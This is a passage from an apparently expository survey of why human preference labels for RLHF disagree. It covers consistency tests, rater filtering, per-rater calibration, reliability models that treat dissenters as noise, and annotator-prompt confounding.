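Forced choices also hide people who have no preference. An even split could come from people with strong opposing preferences or from people who don't care either way, and Saravanan and colleagues show that an explicit "no preference" option tells the two apart. They propose asking further questions or making no judgement when many people choose that option. When few do, they propose personalising if V is large and otherwise treating the disagreement as noise. They tested this rule only on simulated data.

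The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they did, they would look more consistent than they are. Estimating V for a single pair also takes many answers. If V and the share of people with no preference both lie 0.1 from the rule's cut-offs, the paper's bound requires about 15,000 repeats of that pair to guarantee the right decision 95% of the time. The bound is cautious, and the simulations used at most 64 repeats, but in practice a developer would have to average over many pairs.

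There is little evidence from people actually judging the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

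If raters were equally consistent on every comparison, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that each person picks their favored response 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences would then disagree on 32% of pairs. In Anthropic's data, crowdworkers and researchers disagreed on roughly 37%. The tasks were different, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but that much disagreement could easily arise with little difference in values.

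Annotators can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other, even on a question that hardly involves values. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a delay with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point, yet different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (α = 0.33). They may have had different ideas of what "similar" means.

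Calculating V from real data requires ratings of each item by several people and repeat ratings by the same person. PRISM doesn't have several people rating each item, and PluriHarms doesn't have repeat ratings.

### Four kinds of answer

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to divide annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and replies only because the task requires it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. A measurement artefact comes from the task, for instance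 when someone misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the response. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

| Type | Sign | Example: one annotator's scores for the same exchange | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers vary although the item offers nothing to prefer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
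| Constructed preference | Answers depend on the wording or on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Scores contradict the content, or depend on the order | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Answers hold across time, wording, order and related items | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 (unsettled) | Train on it and represent disagreement |

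Four tests check for these signs. The first repeats an item and counts how often the annotator gives the same answer, or a score within about 15 points on a 100-point scale. The second rewords the item without changing its meaning. The third swaps the order of the two responses, which exposes annotators who settle for the first acceptable one. The fourth checks whether an annotator's answers correlate across items about the same value.

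Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repetition test to PRISM. They found 683 cases where one annotator had scored responses to very similar prompts, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. But in 70 of the 136, the prompts were identical and the responses differed, so the annotator may just have liked one response better. In an appendix, they checked 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold and found 55% inconsistent. They do not explain the gap between 20% and 55%. PRISM participants rated several models' answers to the same prompt, so the larger set probably includes many pairs of different responses.

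The researchers then kept only the 44 cases where prompt, response and model were all identical. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 2% isn't an estimate of how many labels in PRISM are genuine, because the cases were selected for inconsistent scores, which excluded settled preferences.

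The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and they classified 3 of those as constructed preferences. The exercise is good evidence that people score small talk erratically, but four cases provide very little evidence about how stable people's values are. PRISM raters also judge replies within whole conversations, so the same "You're welcome!" may have followed a good conversation once and a poor one the next time.

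For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar PluriHarms prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on those three differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

| Equivalent pair | Average harm rating, first and second wording | Annotators who differed by more than 30 points |
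|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app question, individuals' ratings moved a lot in both directions while the average hardly changed, as you would expect if their judgements were unstable. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, so many people found the first wording worse. They may have had a reason, since only that version asks how to increase reactivity "rapidly". A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

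The test also lacks a baseline. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how many ratings would have moved by 30 points without a change in wording. The 16.7% therefore combines the effect of wording with the ordinary instability of ratings.

### Does it help to remove inconsistent raters?

An obvious way to reduce rater error is to remove unreliable annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But the more consistent half of annotators also rated harm 13 points higher on average, and consistency was strongly correlated with average harm rating (r = 0.65). Filtering therefore shifts the data toward stricter judgments, though it may also reduce error.

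Since PluriHarms has no repeated ratings, the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy. They divided this variance by the variance expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 90 gets a low ratio and counts as consistent. Someone who finds one privacy request harmless and another appalling gets a high ratio, even if they would give the same answers next week. The filter can thus favor people who judge by topic over people who judge each request separately.

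The ends of the scale can also make strict people look more consistent. Suppose two people have perfectly steady views and rank ten prompts in the same order, but one is 40 points stricter. Because ratings can't go below 0 or above 100, several of the stricter person's ratings may end up at the same limit.

| | Five severe prompts on one theme | Five mild prompts | Inconsistency ratio for the theme |
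|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0.08 |
| Permissive rater | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 0.26 |

The permissive rater looks three times as inconsistent only because the strict rater's scores can't go past the end of the scale. A theme of mild prompts would reverse the effect, so this explains the correlation only if PluriHarms themes lean towards severe prompts. The published results don't show whether the filter removes noise, a permissive viewpoint, or people whose ratings are near the middle of the scale.

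The 18.6% figure is uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated verdicts by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote. In their appendix, they report that 17 prompts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators. That is 11.3% of the dataset's 150 prompts, so the 18.6% must rest on a different count or a smaller set of prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. They do not report how many verdicts would flip with a random half of the annotators, but some certainly would, since borderline prompts were decided by only five votes.

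Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the inconsistency ratio gives another reason to hesitate before dismissing annotators. Differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the variance that the model assigns to annotators, themes and leftover noise, while differences between themes account for about half. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost nothing. Inconsistency in this sense depends more on the theme than on the person, so a developer might do better to revise the questions on troublesome themes than to dismiss people. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

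A more basic problem with filters that look for unpopular labels is that they can mistake a minority's real preference for noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model while leaving out labels that contradict the consensus on similar texts. They estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another public dataset, may be noise. Their definition of noise assumes that each response has one true score, so a minority's preference counts as noise however firmly people hold it. They also score each response on its own, but an annotator's choice depends on the alternative, so some flagged labels may only reflect how strong or weak the other response was.

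Genuine repeats are a fairer basis for judging a person, but each person needs many of them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, so that each annotator has 15 to 20 repeats. Suppose an ordinary rater repeats a choice 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and a developer removes anyone who repeats fewer than 12 of 20 choices. About one in six ordinary raters would fail, and one in four people who click at random would pass. Such a score is more useful for reducing the weight of some labels than for deciding whom to remove.

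Reading behaviour may supply further evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements to see which parts of a prompt and its responses they read. Annotators who re-read were more likely to agree with others, while those who followed long, looping reading paths were more likely to disagree. Someone who loops between two responses is probably not clicking at random, so their disagreement is more likely to come from a hard choice than from carelessness.

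### When people read the question differently

People can answer carefully and consistently and still be answering different questions. In psychometrics, measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in every group. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains it with a standard model of test scores:

answer = ν + λ · trait + noise

Here λ is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, and ν is the answer's starting level. If both are the same in every group, a developer can compare the groups' scores directly. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only λ to be the same, so one group may give higher answers at every level of the trait. This is a difference in how the groups use the scale, which a developer can often correct. The problem is more serious when the answer reflects different traits in different groups.

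Psychometricians test for differential item functioning by matching people who are alike on the trait a test measures, then checking whether members of different groups still answer a question differently. On a mathematics test, for instance, they would compare how boys and girls of equal overall ability do on a single problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Suppose a student writes, "I failed my exam and feel awful." Response A explains how to register for a resit, and response B offers comfort. Two equally large groups of annotators answer four questions about the pair. The table shows the percentage of each group that chooses A, first if the groups only read "helpful" differently and then if they want different things.

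| Question | Different readings: group 1, group 2 | Different values: group 1, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more usable information? | 88%, 88% | 88%, 88% |
| Which is more comforting? | 12%, 12% | 12%, 12% |
| Which is more helpful? | 88%, 12% | 88%, 12% |
| Which would you rather receive? | 73%, 73% | 88%, 12% |

Consistency checks can't distinguish these worlds. In both worlds, annotators in either group give the same answer 79% of the time when asked twice which response is more helpful. Swapping the order of the responses makes no difference, nor does rewording the question, as long as each group keeps its own reading. The answers may also correlate well across related items, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do so every time.

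The first two questions show that the groups see the same qualities in the responses, and the third shows that they still answer differently about helpfulness. This is differential item functioning, but it appears in both worlds, and only the last question distinguishes them. An analyst who finds a question that works differently in two groups therefore has to find out why, for example by asking annotators how they understood it.

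The right reward model differs between the two worlds. A pooled model trained on the "helpful" labels learns a reward gap of zero in both. A model that conditions on the group learns that group 1 wants information and group 2 wants comfort, which is correct only in the second world. In the first world, it would give comfort to group 2, although 73% of them would rather have the information. A clearer question would have avoided this problem.

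Preference data are harder to test in this way than exams. People taking a mathematics test can be matched on their overall score, but there is no agreed trait on which to match people when comparing their preferences, and the choice of trait can change the result. Asking people which response they would rather receive may also measure a different quality from the one the developer intended. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguity, where the instructions don't say enough, from subjectivity, where the answer depends on an annotator's values or assumptions. It recommends better instructions for both. That suits a task with a right answer, but if the aim is to learn what people prefer, instructions that remove subjective differences also remove information about those preferences.

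High agreement doesn't show that a question works well. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used Rasch measurement, a method from psychometrics that separates a comment's hatefulness from the severity of the person or system rating it. Nine language models answered ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments. The models agreed well about whether a comment called for violence (α = 0.76). Each step up to a stronger answer should require a more hateful comment, but the steps on this question's answer scale were out of order.

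### A bias that everyone shares

The tests so far compare answers between people or within one person's answers, so they can miss an error that affects everyone in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful or distressing work may change what annotators prefer while they do it. They suggest, for instance, that strained raters may favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The evidence that such work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the paper offers no direct evidence that it has affected anyone's preference labels.

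The arithmetic shows why more labels would not help. Let p₀ be the probability that unstrained annotators choose a response, f the share of labels that people give under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The overall probability becomes

p = p₀ + f · δ

With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rate at which raters prefer the favored response rises to 0.53, and collecting more labels does not correct this. The fitted reward gap is then about 0.12. With the earlier tuning penalty of τ = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the favored response by 3.3, which raises its probability from 50% to 77% when the model chooses between the two.

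Agreement between annotators would not reveal a shift caused by strain, and could increase. If strain raised every annotator's chance of choosing a particular response from 50% to 65%, two annotators would agree 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. Repeating a comparison within one session would not reveal the shift either, because the annotator would be in the same state both times.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for preference raters.

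One could test the hypothesis by tracking raters' labels over time. It predicts that their choices drift within a session and as they see more distressing material, even after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable choices would count against it. The most direct version of this test requires each rater's work history, which outsiders don't have.

### In what order should one test?

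The order of the tests matters because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. Judging whether new wording changed people's answers requires knowing how often their answers change when the question stays the same. There is also little point in asking how a group reads a question if its members answer at random.

| Step | Test | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer a "no preference" option, and include some pairs with identical responses | Whether those who do choose have a real preference |
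| 2 | Repeat pairs after a delay, some with the responses in the same order and some swapped | Whether a changed answer means carelessness, indifference or a close call |
| 3 | Reword the question or prompt | Whether the two wordings really mean the same |
| 4 | Compare answers to related pairs | Whether a person is incoherent or draws a distinction the researcher missed |
| 5 | Ask about specific qualities, test for differential item functioning and interview some annotators | Which reading of the question the developer should use |
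| 6 | Compare answers across sessions, sites and working conditions | Whether the conditions changed people's judgement or only came with different tasks |

If a disagreement remains after all six steps, a difference in values is the best remaining explanation. Predicting a rater's new choices from their old ones can't replace step 5, because a rater who consistently misreads can be just as predictable as one who has a consistent preference.

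Few developers will run every test on every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeats alone add 5–10% to the cost of annotation, while a full programme with retests, rewording, comparisons between populations and interviews roughly doubles it. A cheaper plan is to give every rater a few repeated pairs, then reserve the interviews and specific questions for pairs where raters disagree with one another but each answers consistently on repeats.

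## Can a rater's habits be removed without changing anyone's ranking?

Some differences between raters need no diagnosis, because a developer can correct for them without changing which response anyone prefers. Suppose annotator j gives a response with reward r the score

s = α_j · r + β_j + error

The offset β_j is the score rater j gives a response with reward zero, and the slope α_j is the number of points rater j adds for each unit of reward. For example, suppose response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0, leaving out the error for now.

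| Rater | Slope | Offset | Score for A | Score for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Generous | 10 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Compressed | 3 | 60 | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| Reversed | −10 | 60 | 50 | 60 | −10 |

When one person scores both responses, the offset cancels and the difference between the scores is α_j · (r(A) − r(B)). Offsets distort a comparison only when the scores come from different people. For example, the typical rater's 70 for A is lower than the generous rater's 80 for B, although both raters prefer A. PRISM avoids this problem because each participant rated several replies to the same prompt, so both scores in a pair come from one person.

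A positive slope α_j preserves a rater's ranking but can change how reliably their choices follow it. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution with spread c_j, the rater prefers A with probability σ(α_j · gap / c_j), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. If the rater compresses the whole scale, errors included, α_j and c_j shrink by the same factor and the probability stays the same. If only the slope shrinks, the rater chooses the lower-reward response more often.

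An offset also has no effect when a developer tunes a language model, because tuning depends only on differences in reward. But a slope of 2 has the same effect as halving the tuning penalty τ. If the developer only wants to pick the best of several responses, the slope doesn't matter either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a reward used for this purpose only needs to rank the responses correctly.

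However, an offset can reflect a rater's opinion rather than a habit. A PluriHarms rater who scores every prompt 20 points higher than others do ranks the prompts identically, but may think more of them are unacceptable. If a developer blocks every request that scores above 50, removing this rater's offset changes which requests the developer would block based on the rater's scores.

A negative slope reverses the rater's ranking. The rater may have read the slider backwards, or may want the opposite of what the reward measures. No correction with a positive slope can fit this rater, and a developer who flips the sign may be erasing a difference in values.

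### A line for each rater

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), estimates these slopes and offsets without retraining the reward model:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preference pairs. Raj's model for PRISM predicted 64% of the choices of people outside its training data.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the rater's scores from the model's rewards.
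3. Estimate how much slopes really vary between people, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Call the result τ² (a variance, unrelated to the tuning penalty), and set it to zero if it comes out negative.
4. Pull each rater's slope towards the population's:

new slope = ω · (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω) · (population slope), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

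V is the sampling variance of that rater's own slope. It equals the error variance divided by the product of the number of ratings and the variance of the rewards the rater scored, so raters with more ratings keep more of their own slope. PEBS treats offsets the same way, with a separate τ² and V.

In Raj's estimates for PRISM, τ² is 26.2 for slopes and 115.7 for offsets, and the errors have a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Suppose the population line has a slope of 10 and an offset of 60, one rater's line has a slope of 2 and an offset of 80, and the rewards this person rated have mean 0 and variance 1.

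| Number of ratings | Weight on own slope | New slope | Weight on own offset | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 8.2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 6.1 | 0.81 | 76.1 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 3.4 | 0.95 | 79.1 |

After six ratings, PEBS mostly ignores the unusual slope but already accepts more than half of the unusual offset, because people's offsets vary more.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings that the fit had not used.

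| Method | Typical error, in points | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, no calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving people their own lines, and shrinkage adds a little more. Shrinkage helps most when data are scarce. PEBS beats the shared line once each person has about five ratings, while separate lines need about 20 to do so. With around three ratings, PEBS does worse than the shared line. The gain falls to 5.88% when the test holds out whole conversations, and in the main test 28% of raters got worse predictions than from the shared line. Raters with few ratings and truly unusual habits are most likely to get worse predictions, because PEBS pulls their lines most strongly towards everyone else's.

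Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score, was 0.6834 both with the shared line and with PEBS. Raj proves that the two must be equal when every slope is positive, since a rising line never changes which of two rewards is larger. PEBS can therefore improve the predicted size of differences, but it can't correct the order when the pooled reward ranks two responses opposite to the rater's preference.

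After shrinkage, only one rater had a negative slope, at −0.33. There may have been more raters whose ratings fell as the pooled reward rose, because shrinkage can hide a reversal. In the example above, a rater whose own slope is −10 would get a new slope of 5.6 after six ratings, 0.3 after 20 and −6.5 after 100. With 20 ratings, PEBS would represent this person as having almost no preference.

### How much of the gain concerns preferences?

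Raj tested the two corrections separately on PRISM. Correcting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain also appeared when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. This gain comes from learning that some people give higher scores than others, which requires no knowledge of what they like.

Most of the 8.58% therefore comes from offsets, which cancel in any comparison by one person. The smaller gain from slopes does need a real reward signal. Raj also found that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, while the median change was near zero. Raj attributes the drop to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but an offset can't affect the loss on a pair that one person judged, so the improvement must have come from the slopes.

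PluriHarms gave a less tidy result. Both corrections together reduced the error by 9.66%, but either one alone increased it.

The meaning of the slopes is also uncertain. Raj attributes their variation on PRISM mainly to differences in values, because it is much larger than noise within raters would produce. But a lasting habit of hardly moving the slider would produce such variation too. A rater could also have a small slope because they care about qualities that the pooled reward doesn't measure, in which case their actual preferences end up in the line's error term. Demographic traits explain little of either the slopes or the offsets.

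PEBS reduced the error on PRISM and PluriHarms with all three reward models that Raj tried, but its results on HelpSteer2 were mixed. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five quality scores, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error on that score by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3-medium, but nearly tripled it with Llama-3-8B and roughly doubled it with Yi-1.5-34B. The result with Mistral-Small was inconclusive. In the two clear failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to everything. A line fitted to an almost constant input has a very unstable slope, which could explain the larger errors, though Raj treats the narrow spread as a symptom and not a proven cause. Since the five "raters" were not people, these failures are mainly a reason to check that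 the rewards vary before calibrating.

The MultiPref result matters more for preference data because MultiPref's annotators compare two responses directly. A formula that had predicted the gain on four sets of ratings to within 0.2 percentage points predicted an 18% gain on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to the formula's assumption that variation is normally distributed. Little gain would be expected anyway, because a direct comparison isn't affected by a rater's personal baseline, and the only habit left to correct is favouring the first or second position.

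### Scoring the rater's reliability

When raters only choose between responses, they have no slider to calibrate, so researchers often estimate how reliable each rater is instead. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one true label. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then uses those rates to calculate how probable each label is, re-estimates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats.

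Suppose two raters who are each right 70% of the time choose y, and one who is right 95% of the time chooses y′. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that y is better are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.29, or a probability of 22%, so y′ is probably better even though most of the raters chose y.

The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities, so it assumes their errors are independent. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems from conflicting judgements, makes the same assumption and warns that correlated biases or social influence can violate it. Raters who share values are an obvious case, since they will all "err" on the same items.

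*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies Dawid and Skene's model to preference pairs, with a tie as a third possible label. The 227 annotators in MultiPref had an average reliability of 0.65, and most of the very low scores belonged to people who had given few labels. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple aggregation, and dropped them from training. Language models trained on the remaining pairs mostly did better on standard benchmarks. But some of the dropped pairs may be ones on which people firmly disagreed, and a benchmark with a single standard of quality can't measure the loss of those pairs.

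Another approach gives each annotator a rationality parameter. Liu and colleagues describe the usual form, written here with ρ_j for annotator j's rationality:

P(j prefers y to y′) = σ(ρ_j · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

When ρ_j is 0, the person picks at random, and when it is high, they almost always pick the response with the higher shared reward. ρ_j is the ratio of slope to error described earlier. Liu and colleagues object that one number per person is restrictive, since someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others, and they describe variants in which ρ_j changes with the context.

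A third parameter, attentiveness, appears in *Users as Annotators*. If a share p of the whole population prefers y, user j chooses it with probability

½ + η_j · (p − ½), where η_j lies between 0 and 1

A fully attentive user (η_j = 1) chooses like a random member of the population, and a user with η_j = 0 chooses between the two answers at random. The method shows people answers from a stronger and a weaker language model, then infers attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger model's answer. This requires knowing p, the fraction of the population that prefers the stronger model's answer. Someone who chooses that answer 60% of the time could be fully attentive if 60% of people prefer it, or only 20% attentive if everybody does.

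The paper keeps the most attentive 80% of users in its main experiment. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency among PluriHarms annotators varies by degree, with no separate group of bad annotators.

### How a dissenter becomes noise

All these models assume that people share one reward or one true label and differ only in how well they report it. Sun and colleagues interpret even the random noise in the Bradley–Terry model this way, as annotators' personal biases about one true utility, so disagreement between people is error by definition.

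Now consider an annotator who consistently wants the opposite of the shared reward. For each comparison i, let d_i be the shared reward of the response this person chose minus that of the one they rejected. The log-likelihood of their choices is

Σ log σ(ρ · d_i)

The derivative of the log-likelihood at ρ = 0 is ½ Σ d_i. Because the log-likelihood is concave, it falls throughout ρ > 0 if Σ d_i is negative. If ρ cannot be negative, the best estimate is then exactly zero. A rater who on balance chooses responses with lower shared reward gets this estimate, however carefully and consistently they choose.

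The same happens with attentiveness. Suppose 80% of the population prefers y and the dissenter chooses it 20% of the time. Matching that rate requires ½ + 0.3η = 0.2, or η = −1, but the closest permitted value is 0.

At zero reliability, each of the person's labels has a probability of 50% whatever the rewards are, so the labels have no effect on training. The model treats the dissenter's labels the same way as those of a person who clicks at random. In the bluntness example, the model would learn the same reward as if the developer had dropped the minority's labels.

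The model treats partial disagreement as carelessness. Suppose a rater agrees with the shared ranking on six of ten pairs, all with a reward gap of 1, and firmly disagrees on the other four. Their estimated rationality is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the model gives less weight to all their choices, including the six that match the shared ranking.

Some methods go further and reverse the dissenter's votes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a probability η of labelling correctly. If the current model gives the annotator's choice a probability p, the chance that the label is correct is

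w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The annotator's new η is the average of these values. Cao and colleagues start η at 0.9. If a dissenter always chooses a response to which the model gives a 26.9% probability, and the model stays fixed, η falls from 0.90 to 0.77, 0.55, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.06. Training gives the reversed label a weight of 1 − w, so this person's votes soon count almost fully for the other side. A model that allows negative rationality also reverses the dissenter's votes if it still fits only one reward, although the dissent is at least visible in the negative number.

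Which camp counts as reliable depends on an assumption. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give every comparison its own weight w, with 1 for trusting the label, ½ for ignoring it and 0 for reversing it. They note that reversing all the labels and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Similarly, if two camps always disagree, "the majority is always right and the minority always wrong" fits as well as the opposite, whatever the sizes of the camps. Luo and colleagues choose between such equally good fits by starting from a model that treats all the labels as reliable and penalising departures from that assumption.

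The experiments behind these methods give little information about dissenters. *Users as Annotators* simulated its users, and every attentive one followed the same reward model. Cao and colleagues added artificial noise and recovered the known reliabilities, and Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of labels. These tests show that the methods can find errors when the contrary labels are errors. Cao and colleagues also trained on labels from MultiPref's real annotators and improved results on a benchmark scored by an automatic judge, but such a judge doesn't represent the annotators whose labels lost weight.

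### Data that would expose the mistake

The simplest check is to allow negative reliability estimates and see which annotators get them. This needs annotator identities and enough labels per person. When the reward gap is 1, a dissenter picks the lower-reward response about 73% of the time, or about 14 times in 19 comparisons, the median number in PRISM. Someone clicking at random would do so at least 14 times about 3% of the time, which would produce many false dissenters in a large dataset. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, that chance falls to about 0.01%. A single label provides little evidence. Luo and colleagues prove that any test for a reversed label errs at least 27% of the time, even if the true gap is known to be 1 and reversed labels are as common as ordinary ones.

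Repeating comparisons distinguishes a dissenter from someone answering at random more directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this method with the common practice of checking annotators against an expert in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They show that an annotator agrees with the expert with probability (1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ measures how closely the expert's preferences match the annotator's when the annotator is careful. On repeated pairs, the annotator gives the same answer with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for careful annotators who still change their answers. The table uses δ = 0.1, with c̄ = 0.5 for a typical annotator and −0.5 for a dissenter.

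| Annotator | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and typical | 75% | 95% |
| Careful dissenter | 25% | 95% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% |

Checking raters against an expert would rank the careful dissenter below someone who never reads the responses. Asking raters to repeat comparisons would avoid this problem, but it works well only if δ is small. In the earlier study of ChatGPT users, people repeated 68% of their choices, which implies η(1 − δ) = 0.36. They could have been careless, or careful but often nearly indifferent.

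A consistently negative estimate can also come from a rater who uses the buttons backwards or misunderstood the task. The developer can check for this with pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a correct answer and a garbled one. A rater who has the buttons backwards will get these pairs wrong too. If a rater gets them right and disagrees with others only when the answers differ in bluntness, the rater probably dislikes blunt answers. The developer can then fit a separate reward to that rater's choices and test whether it predicts new ones better than the shared reward does.

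## What if different groups of annotators judged different prompts?

A reward model fitted to one rater or group is trained only on the comparisons those people made. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, and in HH-RLHF, the workers' instructions determined what kind of prompt they wrote. If the same trait affects both what people ask and which answers they prefer, the annotator is a confounder, and a reward model can fit a difference between people as if it were a difference between prompts.

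### Experts with niche questions

In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and like technical answers. Suppose half of the annotators are experts and half are lay people, and each comparison is between a technical and a plain answer. Whatever the question, the technical answer's reward is 1 higher than the plain answer's for experts and 1 lower for lay people. Experts made a share ρ of the comparisons on niche questions, and lay people made the same share of those on everyday questions. A pooled reward model that takes the prompt as input then learns the following.

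| ρ | Technical answer chosen on niche questions | Learned gap, niche questions | Learned gap, everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 0.78 | −0.78 |
| 0.75 | 62% | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the model learns that technical answers suit niche questions and plain answers suit everyday ones, although nobody's taste depends on the question. A parent who asks about a child's rare disease would get jargon. With the earlier tuning penalty of τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.78 multiplies the odds of the technical answer by more than 2,000.

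Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help. Write c for the annotator's group and L = 1 for choosing the technical answer. On a given prompt and pair, the pooled model estimates

Σ_c P(c | x, y, y′) · P(L = 1 | x, y, y′, c)

whereas the choice rate of the whole population would be

Σ_c P(c) · P(L = 1 | x, y, y′, c)

The two sums differ only in their weights. The first weights each group by how often it judged this kind of prompt, and the second by its share of the population. The first can be more useful. If experts ask 90% of the niche questions after release, a model that answers them technically will please most of the people who ask. It will still fail the other 10%, and it will fail more people if the share of experts falls.

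Tuning can also make a confounded signal stronger than it was in the data. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) showed this with answers from a question-and-answer site for academics, where posts from Mondays get higher scores than posts from Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and built preference pairs from the scores. A model trained only to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers, close to the one in seven you would expect. A model tuned on the preference pairs used it in 21.2%. The confounder here is the day of the week rather than a group of annotators, but in both cases something outside the text affects both the text and its score.

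### Unconfoundedness and overlap

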